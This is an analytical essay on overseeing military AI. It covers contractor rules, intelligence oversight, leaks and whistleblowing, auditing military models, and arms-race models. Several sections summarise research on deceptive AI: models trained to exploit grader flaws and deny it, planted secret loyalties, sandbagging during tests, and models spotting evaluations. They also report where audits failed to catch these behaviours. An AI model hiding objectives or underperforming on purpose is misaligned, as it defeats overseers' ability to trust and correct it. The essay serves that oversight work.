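Congress can also question the companies, which have their own records of what they built and what officials asked for. On 20 November 2026 President Trump made this harder with Executive Order 14438. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that contractors must immediately notify the White House and the agency they work for of "any pending or future congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's qualified right to keep certain deliberations confidential. Subcontractors have the same duties. Agencies must consider penalties for companies that disobey, including cancelling their contracts and barring them from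 new ones.

The order does not forbid contractors from speaking to Congress, and its withholding rule covers only privileged communications, which might not include a company's own safety tests of a model. But the order sets no deadline for the White House to decide, so a cautious company could wait months before handing over even unprivileged records.

The administration argued that officials need to share sensitive matters with contractors without fearing that Congress will obtain them. Otherwise, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026), agencies will share less and critical programmes will stall. The order also cites duplicated legal work and contractors who do not know the government's position. The confidentiality argument has some merit, since an Air Force officer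 might be less frank with an engineer about a system's weaknesses if the conversation could come up in a hearing. But the order covers all contractors and came less than three weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, which suggests that the administration also wanted to limit investigations of itself.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. She argued in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (2026) that contractors must choose between a risk to their business now and contempt proceedings later. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reported that lawyers at three firms had noted that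 the order does not override Congress's subpoena power. Two of the firms doubted that a contractor could safely rely on an agency's claim of privilege rather than the president's. The third, Arnold & Porter, asked whether the order also covers requests from GAO. If it does, the White House could learn of an auditor's questions to an AI company before the company answered them.

Commentators expect lawsuits over whether procurement law authorises the order, over Congress's subpoena power and over contractors' freedom of speech, according to The National Law Review's *A Highwire Act*. None appears to have been filed by 1 December, when Arnold & Porter published *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). The White House budget office still had to write guidance on applying the order. The first real test will probably come after the new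 Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

The order could already affect inquiries about AI, because it covers requests that were pending when Trump signed it. Senator Warren had asked seven companies in July about the limits in their Pentagon agreements, though the order does not make clear whether a letter from one senator counts as a request. The order also makes refusals harder to interpret. If OpenAI had declined to answer Warren before the order, she could have drawn some conclusion about the company, but the White House might be responsible for a refusal made afterward.

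### How the Dutch oversee intelligence

Dutch intelligence services need a minister's approval to hack a computer or tap an internet cable, and a separate commission, known as the TIB, must normally agree that the operation is lawful before it begins. The TIB's refusal is binding. At least two of its three members must have experience as judges, and the third brings technical expertise.

A second body, the CTIVD, reviews what the civilian and military intelligence services have done. Its investigators can search the services' systems directly, so they depend less on officials to choose the files. It publishes its findings and puts secret details in a classified annex. In 2022, for instance, it reported inadequate safeguards on commercial tools that the services used to search huge collections of online personal data. Outsiders could learn from the report what kind of tool the services had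 and what was wrong with its use, without seeing the names of the services' targets.

This model does better than most American oversight on direct access and technical competence, but the government can still change it. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over a bill that moved some checks from before an operation to during it. Parliament passed the bill, which took effect in 2024 and gave the CTIVD power to stop some operations already under way. Both bodies deal mainly with whether an intelligence service acted lawfully. Neither has general authority over the Dutch army's weapons, so the CTIVD could examine an algorithm that a military intelligence analyst uses but not one that steers an army drone.

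### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same that month.

These promises cannot give anyone access to a classified programme. A company can give an evaluator access to its own offices and records, but only the government can grant a clearance and decide that the evaluator needs to know about a particular project. Anthropic's staff cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and neither could an evaluator at the company. OpenAI has engineers with clearances, but they could not lawfully brief an uncleared evaluator on classified work.

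Embedded evaluators could still learn useful things about what a company supplies. If OpenAI used its ordinary systems to train a military model to refuse fewer requests, an evaluator with broad access might notice. Whether the evaluator could publish the finding would depend on the terms of their access and on whether the government had classified the project.

Government AI institutes are in a better position because their staff can get clearances. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models for dangers to national security and work with agencies that handle secrets. Some of this testing is classified, including the cyber assessments that Trump ordered in June 2026. However, the institutes examine models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. Neither has a general right to inspect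 how its own country's armed forces use a model, so even a cleared tester who knows what a model can do may not know which targets the military has used it to rank.

### Google employees and Project Maven

Employees sometimes reveal work that no overseer has reported on. Gizmodo disclosed Google's part in Project Maven in March 2018, after staff had discussed it on an internal mailing list. In a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, more than 3,000 employees said that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project. About a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

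Google had said that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Its managers told employees that the contract was worth just $9 million. Internal emails obtained by Gizmodo showed that its sales staff expected $15 million at first and eventually as much as $250 million a year. The emails are much better evidence of the company's commercial aims than its public statements are, because employees wrote them to plan business and did not expect outsiders to read them. They do not show that Google intended to build weapons, and the sales forecasts may have been too optimistic.

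The employees knew Google's side of the project but could not see what the military did with the images after the software flagged them. Much of what they knew was unclassified, so thousands of people could discuss it without risking prison. Far fewer employees would know about similar work on a network at Impact Level 6 or 7, and those who did would break the law by describing it on a company mailing list.

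### The Lavender disclosures

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. He had interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had been directly involved in using AI to choose targets. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Two said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant.

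The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules required analysts to check each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

The army and the officers both say that Lavender exists and that analysts used it when they selected targets. They disagree about whether it scored people and, above all, about how carefully anyone checked the results. The army mostly described what its rules required, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate if the officers ignored the rules or spent only 20 seconds applying them.

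Some evidence that the army had such technology does not depend on the six officers. *The Guardian* found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new militants by their similarity to known ones. He also said that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes the army's denial hard to accept as worded, but it does not confirm the error rate, the 20 seconds or the permitted number of civilian deaths. The public still depends mainly on the officers for those figures. Their accounts support each other, but they may have served in the same units and shared the same view of the war.

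The officers' accounts are better evidence of conduct than of intention. An army that let officers approve targets in seconds may have wanted as many strikes as possible, or it may have trusted a system too much because an early check of its results had gone well. Only the orders and the records of that check could show which explanation is right, and neither is public.

### Lawful channels for people with clearances

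Under a 1998 US law, employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

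Members of the armed forces have separate protection when they speak to Congress or an inspector general. Another law lets employees of defence contractors report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or dangers to public safety to Congress, an inspector general or GAO, but it does not cover the intelligence agencies, which have their own rules.

These channels suit someone who has seen a crime much better than someone who has seen a lawful use that would alarm the public, because the 1998 law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" from its definition of an urgent concern. Suppose an OpenAI engineer posted to a combatant command learned that officers planned to let a model choose targets, and that department policy allowed it. The engineer could not be sure that the plan qualified as an urgent concern, even though outsiders would need this kind of information to judge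 the department's intentions.

Officials can also delay a complaint that does qualify. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the law's definition. Congress got it only after the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

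Retaliation is illegal but hard to prove, especially when it involves revoking a clearance. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, judges have rarely reviewed the reasons for revoking one, and a person without a clearance cannot do classified work for any employer. Executive Order 14438 adds uncertainty because it does not mention whistleblower protections. Tillipman pointed out that existing law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but does not protect a company from losing its contracts because it answered a congressional request.

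A newer law, California's SB 53, protects employees who assess safety risks at large frontier developers from being punished for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It does not permit these employees to disclose classified information. Someone who gives such information to a journalist can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, which allows no public-interest defence. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021 for leaking documents about US drone strikes.

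### Why leaks are a selective sample

People who risk talking to journalists are not typical of their colleagues. If 50 of the 1,000 people on a programme think it abusive, and 10 per cent of those critics and 0.1 per cent of the others talk to journalists, reporters will hear from about five critics and one defender, even though only 5 per cent of the staff think the programme abusive. Journalists also select which accounts to report, and an officer saying that the checks worked as intended is rarely news. Defectors from secret weapons programmes pose a similar problem, and a foreign government often chooses which of them to believe.

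The five critics could still be right about what happened. Outsiders should therefore use leaks mainly for specific claims that someone else could check, such as a date, a document or the name of a system, and be much more careful with claims about how often something occurred. The emails about Google's expected revenue were useful because they did not depend on the opinions of whoever leaked them.

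The absence of leaks is also easy to misread, because it offers some reassurance about a large programme such as Maven but almost none about a small one. If each insider has a one in a thousand chance of exposing an abuse in a given year, independently of the others, a programme with 2,000 staff has an 86 per cent chance of a leak within the year. A special access programme with 40 staff has a chance of about 4 per cent. AI could make the absence of leaks even less reassuring, because work that once needed hundreds of analysts may soon need only a few, and a model will not report abuses to journalists unless someone has built it to do so.

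## Testing the models that armed forces receive

An auditor with access to a military model can ask it thousands of questions and sometimes examine its internal workings. These tests mostly measure capability, which for a general-purpose model is weak evidence of what its maker or customer wanted. A difference between the military model and its public version is better evidence, because if someone chose that difference and paid for the training, it reflects the aims of one or the other. Training also has side effects, so the auditor has to work out which differences were deliberate.

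### The known military versions

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its models for US national security customers, in June 2025. According to the company's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, languages important to security agencies, and cybersecurity data. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information". A public model might mistake a file marked secret for a leak and decline to summarise it, so an agency could want this change for routine work. A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

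Outsiders know of OpenAI's "Mission Models" only from contract papers, which include the disputed clause on refusals. More is public about two other versions, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which the Department of Defense added to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Both may handle sensitive but unclassified data there. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the department intends ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that more than 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil.

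*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the new models as "military-tuned". That could mean the companies retrained them on military material, gave them new instructions, or just moved them to secure servers. The department's announcement, quoted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), said ChatGPT Mil "brings a familiar commercial experience" to the site and listed features such as chat and file handling. This suggests a fairly ordinary ChatGPT but does not rule out retraining.

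Outsiders have no confirmed safety report on any of these versions. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement cites no published results. Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, when they release a public model. It is unclear whether any of Anthropic's cards covers Claude Gov. The launch announcements for ChatGPT Mil and Grok, as MeriTalk and Vincent describe them, mention clearance to hold sensitive data, which concerns the security of the servers rather than the behaviour of the model. A card for the public version would only partly substitute for one on the military version, because it could not show how the military version handles requests that the two treat differently.

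### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate is the share of test prompts that a model declines to answer, so it depends heavily on the prompts. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well public models answer questions about military rules, found few refusals. The highest rate was 1.7 per cent, or nine questions, for the Chinese model Qwen 3 Next 80B. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts chosen because current models were likely to refuse them. A model could refuse 1 per cent of the first set of prompts and most of the second. A contract that calls for "minimal refusal rates" is therefore vague unless it names the test.

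The researchers who ran the second test counted refusals by first searching each answer for typical refusal phrases and then having another model judge the result. The judge separated outright refusals from soft deflections and from cases where the tested model lacked information. When used alone, the judge often marked complete answers as refusals because the alarming content triggered its own safety training. The combined method might still miss an evasive answer that contains none of the usual phrases.

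Armed forces have a legitimate reason to want few refusals, because a soldier who asks what the rules forbid needs an answer. *ARMOR 2025* notes that the rare refusals tend to cluster in high-stakes situations, such as questions about whom soldiers may attack or how they must treat detainees. But a model that answers everything would also help an officer draw up a list of protest organisers, so a low overall refusal rate is little evidence for one aim over the other.

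Separate refusal rates for different kinds of request would be more informative than one overall rate. Suppose an auditor writes 200 requests that a lawful army would need to make, such as how to treat nerve agent casualties, and 200 that mainly serve abuse, such as ranking a city's journalists by their hostility to the president. Model A refuses 2 per cent of each list, while model B refuses 2 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second. B's results are good evidence that someone wanted to prevent abuse, while A's are weaker evidence of bad aims, because its maker may have removed refusals of every kind to avoid having to sort them. A buyer who asked only for a low overall rate would choose A, at 2 per cent, over B, at 46 per cent.

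### Hidden objectives and secret loyalties

An auditor can find a refusal by making the right request, but a hidden objective may not change a model's ordinary answers. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls a hidden objective a secret loyalty if someone planted it to serve a particular actor. This actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or one executive. The loyalty might appear only after a trigger such as a password, or the model might check every conversation for chances to help the principal.

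The worry about military models comes largely from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They argued that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A leader whose AI systems did enough of these people's work would no longer need them. Some systems might be openly loyal to a head of state. Others might appear law-abiding in every inspection but serve someone else in a crisis. The worry applies to future systems that control weapons or essential government work, not to chatbots that fill in travel forms.

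One public case shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motive from such behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* refers to a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should match its company's opinions, and changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is right, the model acted as if it were loyal to Musk although nobody had planned it. Only the training records and internal messages could rule out a deliberate plan.

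*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats secret loyalties as a serious risk, but one that is easier to defend against than a model that develops bad aims by accident. The list of likely principals is short, perhaps 25 high-priority people, so auditors can test for each. A loyalty planted at one company is probably absent from its rivals' models, so a customer can have several models check each other's work. Training a model to be loyal to one dictator could also lead it to praise dictators in general, which would reveal the loyalty, but the essay puts little weight on this because the loyalties that researchers have trained so far stayed narrow.

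The Pentagon's move to several suppliers makes it possible to check their models against each other. This would help against a disloyal engineer at one company, but much less against a defence minister who required every supplier to build the same loyalty into its models, because the models would then agree.

The developer may also be a victim of tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders and terrorists among the possible culprits. Insiders can reach the training systems directly, while terrorists would probably have to plant material in public datasets. An auditor who discovered a model's loyalty to a particular party would not necessarily know who had put it there.

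### How auditors searched for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted an objective in a language model and tested whether auditors could find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automated grader that scores their answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents describing 52 faults in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others too, pursuing high scores at the user's expense, and did not admit this when asked.

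Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while the fourth could only converse with it. The first three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth did not. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because only one team had restricted access and it may have been unlucky. The experiment also does not show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the three successful teams had both.

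Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

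The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that examined the internals did worse than the best tool and sometimes worse than conversation alone, partly because agents followed false leads or failed to recognise useful evidence. The average success rate on the hardest group of models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

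The AuditBench agents did not have the training data, which the three successful teams in 2025 did, so these results do not establish that access to the internals is worth little. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that conversational tests missed a model's planted loyalty to a politician when auditors did not know whom it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. Checks of the training data did flag suspicious examples. With present tools, an auditor may gain more from the data than from the weights, although Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that passes such checks.

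Every model in AuditBench had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by including innocent models. A team led by Britain's AI Security Institute built five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. The other three were innocent but had odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals, but they classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones.

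In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, and the auditors caught the sandbagging model they had missed earlier. They still got three of the five wrong, because training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. The set-up is close to the military problem because the builders acted as a dishonest developer would, but one game with one team of auditors cannot establish a general error rate.

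An auditor of a military model should therefore ask to see its training data and to train a copy, as well as to converse with it. The first two requests would be hard to grant, because the data may include classified documents and trade secrets. Without that access, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. For example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one, and an audit by conversation detects it 35.5 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability only to 6.7 per cent.

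### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Auditors can give a more exact answer to a narrower question, namely how often a model fails on a defined type of request. Suppose they draw 3,000 prompts independently from the requests that logistics staff make, and the model handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

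(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 per cent

If a model's true failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, it would pass 3,000 tests in a row less than one time in 20. But if each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users made one request a day similar to those tested, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,700 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, auditors would need about three million tests without a failure.

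The tests must also be independent. If the auditors wrote 30 questions and rephrased each one 100 times, the model might respond the same way to every version of a question. In the worst case, the auditors would have only 30 independent tests, and the bound would rise to about 10 per cent.

The bound covers only requests like those tested. Logistics prompts don't show how the model ranks targets, and they would almost certainly never trigger a loyalty that needs a secret password. Even without a password, 3,000 tests would miss a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 about 97 per cent of the time, yet that behaviour would appear about ten times in a million conversations.

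A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that finding no failures is then no longer strong evidence that the model will behave well in real use. It recommends checking whether the model's internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. Secrecy makes this problem worse, because an auditor without security clearance cannot use real classified files and has to invent substitutes, which the model might recognise as fake.

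The bound also does not apply to a different model. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all work on Maven. Vincent quotes him saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. If an auditor had cleared Claude for use in Maven that January, the result would not have been evidence about either replacement.

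### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An auditor who has tested a model can record a cryptographic hash of its files, which is a short string of characters calculated from them. Changing even one of the model's billions of numbers produces a completely different hash, and finding other files with the same hash is practically impossible. If the military later calculates the hash of the model on its classified network and gets the same string, the files are identical. The hash reveals almost nothing about the files, so officials could in principle release it without exposing the model.

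However, a dishonest operator could simply copy the expected string from the auditor's report. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this, and works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the server a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old reply.
2. A protected part of the server's hardware calculates the hash of the software and model files as they load.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
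4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's matching public key.

The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The server also needs software that includes the model in its measurement, since attestation often covers only the programs that start the machine. A valid reply covers only one server at one moment, so the military could run an approved model on that server and an altered copy on another that the auditor doesn't know about.

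The hash also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, which is more than its weights.

| Change after the test | Does the hash of the original weights change? |
|---|---|
| Further training saved into the weights | Yes |
| A small add-on file, called an adapter, loaded beside them | No |
| A new system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation | No |
| A filter that blocks fewer requests | No |
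| Access to new databases or tools | No |

AuditBench shows why these additions matter. The researchers planted the hidden behaviours by training adapters for an ordinary public model, then gave each finished model a system prompt saying it was PRISM-4, a fictional model. Some of the models had learned their behaviour from documents about PRISM-4, so an auditor who left out that prompt might have seen nothing unusual.

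Even a complete hash shows only that something has changed. Further training might correct a translation error or remove the model's objections to ranking journalists, and the hash would change either way. The auditor would have to repeat the relevant tests after each update, or the military would have to run an old model while it waited. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so a yearly inspection would miss most such changes. The auditor would need attestation each time the system starts and a record of every system prompt used, but on a classified network the prompts may be secret.

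The way a company delivers its model also affects how long a test stays valid. Since Anthropic has no access to Claude on the department's systems, the tested weights should stay the same until the department changes them or installs a new version. OpenAI delivers its model through the cloud, so it can fix faults quickly but can also change the system after an auditor has approved it.

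## How secrecy affects trust between rival states

A rival government cannot run any of these tests. China's armed forces will not let an American auditor test their models, nor will the Pentagon let a Chinese auditor test ChatGPT Mil. Each side has to guess what the other is building and prepare in case it is more threatening than they guessed. The other side sees some of those preparations and has to guess what they are for.

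A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe, even if nobody wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is worse when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. They often cannot tell with military AI, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own networks can usually find them in a rival's too.

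### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two states each choose between restraining a military AI programme and racing ahead with it. These invented numbers show how much each state values the possible outcomes:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, the two choices are worth, on average:

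restraining: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Restraint is worthwhile only if 4p is at least p + 2, where p is the probability that the rival also shows restraint, so p must be at least two-thirds. A state that is only 60 per cent confident of its rival's restraint will therefore race, although it would prefer that neither did.

Secrecy can push confidence below that threshold even when both states would rather hold back. For example, each might be 90 per cent sure that the other prefers restraint. But because each knows that the other cannot see into its secret programmes, it might be only 70 per cent sure that a rival who prefers restraint will trust it enough to hold back. Each then puts the chance that the other will hold back at 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Both states race and get 2 instead of 4 because each doubts that the other trusts it, even though each is fairly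 sure of the other's preference.

Inspection can restore some trust. Suppose a state is 60 per cent confident that its rival is not racing. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a racing rival and find nothing, the state's confidence rises to 88 per cent, which is enough for it to hold back. If secrecy cuts the inspectors' chance to 10 per cent, a clean result raises confidence only to 62.5 per cent, and the state still races.

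Openness can also help by making misplaced trust less harmful. If early warning let a state respond in time, so that showing restraint while its rival raced was worth 1 instead of 0, the confidence it needed in the rival's restraint would fall from two-thirds to a half.

All this assumes that mutual restraint is worth more to each state than winning the race. If winning were worth more, a state would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and reassurance would change nothing. Harris and Harris, who run the US consultancy Gladstone AI, see the stakes in roughly this second way in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks, to give whoever first builds and controls it a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit,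 think in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that if such systems are built soon, people will most likely lose control of them and die out, in which case winning the race is worth very little. Two governments could therefore know everything about each other's programmes and still disagree about whether winning is worth more than mutual restraint.

### Inspection can expose the state that allows it

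In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer one reason why rivals do not agree to inspections more often. To rely on an agreement, a state needs enough access to its rival's forces to be sure that the rival is complying, but the same access may show it where those forces are, how strong they are and how to destroy them. If the state needs more access than its rival can safely allow, no inspection will satisfy both, even if both would have kept the agreement. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

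In the worked game, a state that is 60 per cent confident that its rival is not racing needs an inspection that would catch at least one in four racing rivals, the rate at which a clean result raises its confidence to the required two-thirds. If the rival thinks that any inspection able to catch more than one in ten would reveal too much, the two states cannot reach a deal.

If American inspectors wanted to confirm that a Chinese command does not let a model choose targets without human approval, they would need to see the software that connects the model to the weapons, the records of who approved each strike, and the servers themselves. An attacker could use this information to work out which connections to jam, how long an officer takes to decide, and where to aim a missile. A Chinese general who followed the rule would therefore have the same reason to refuse the inspection as one who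 broke it.

Inspecting an AI model also carries a risk of theft that counting warheads does not. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that a model's weights are only files, which someone with unrestricted access could easily copy. Even an inspector who could only converse with the model might collect enough answers to train a smaller imitation of it, because an audit requires a long series of questions to produce a meaningful result.

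Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology looks the same in civilian and military use and is spread throughout the economy. General-purpose AI is close to the worst case on both counts. Inspectors would have to visit commercial data centres as well as army bases, and at the data centres they would see company secrets unrelated to weapons.

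Coe and Vaynman's result depends on inspectors being unable to learn the facts that would reassure them without also learning facts that endanger the inspected state. Some methods for checking computing facilities try to separate the two, for example by confirming how many chips a building holds without revealing what runs on them. The result also depends on how much harm exposure would do. For example, a state with spare data centres that its rival has not found can more safely let inspectors into the others.

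### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In the cases considered so far, more openness helped whenever the states could bear the exposure. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first appeared in 2013, found that more openness does not always help.

In one model, several teams are already racing to build a powerful AI system. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team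 as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. Let L be the lead, s the leader's safety level and e the hostility between the teams. If the follower accepts defeat, its average payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − L, which gives it an average payoff of about s − L. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − L is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to L ÷ e, capped at 1. At full hostility, a leader with a lead of 0.1 runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 reduces the risk to 20 per cent.

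Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that danger rises as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Solving the model for two teams gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the average risk of disaster when chance is equally likely to give a team any capability in the range:

| Capability range and hostility | No capabilities known | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
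|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The largest increases in risk come when teams learn their own capabilities. Real governments already have some idea of theirs, so the effect of also learning a rival's matters more in practice. If capabilities vary widely and teams see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, learning the rival's capabilities raises the average risk of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. If they see a rival's success as only half as bad and capabilities vary less, it lowers the average risk from 56 to 42 per cent.

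In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager explained why information about rivals' capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Teams that discover they are far apart can relax, because the follower is unlikely to catch up. Teams that discover they are close cut corners. In their model, better performance raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a larger effect on that chance. Whether two states should reveal their capabilities therefore depends partly on how close they are, which they may not know until they have revealed them.

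Both race models assume that safety work slows development and that everyone has already decided to compete, whereas in the first game the states are still deciding whether to race. The results are compatible because evidence that a rival is holding back can prevent a race, while evidence that a rival is six months behind may speed one up. An agreement that lets inspectors confirm that a certain kind of system does not exist would therefore be safer than an exchange of test scores. The two kinds of evidence are hard to separate, however, since an inspector who confirms that a data centre is idle also learns how large it is.

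### Closed national projects and mutual sabotage

Some of the best-known US proposals would make AI programmes harder to inspect. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Harris and Harris spent the year to April 2025 studying how the government could run and protect such a project.

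Harris and Harris base their main argument on espionage. They claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States, and that it may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. Some of the evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, but the broader claim relies heavily on interviews with unnamed insiders. Passages in the published version are also blacked out, with the length of the gaps randomised, so readers cannot tell how much is missing. The theft of secrets is a real problem, but outsiders cannot check whether it is as extensive as they claim.

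They want the project to have a new, heavily secured data centre and to work from the start with intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. If they are right about the spying, China can currently see much of what American developers are doing. The project would block that view, and the published plan would give China reason to expect sabotage. In terms of the first game, this would lower China's confidence that the United States was holding back.

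A project could be secure without being completely secret. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, have described five levels of protection for AI models, the highest of which should withstand the most capable state spy agencies. Sella Nevo, who led that work, told AI Frontiers that most of a developer's staff do not need direct access to a model's weights and would not have to work under the strictest rules. A government could therefore protect the weights while publishing the project's existence, its purpose and the names of its overseers. This would give a rival some claims to test, though it would not prove the government's intentions.

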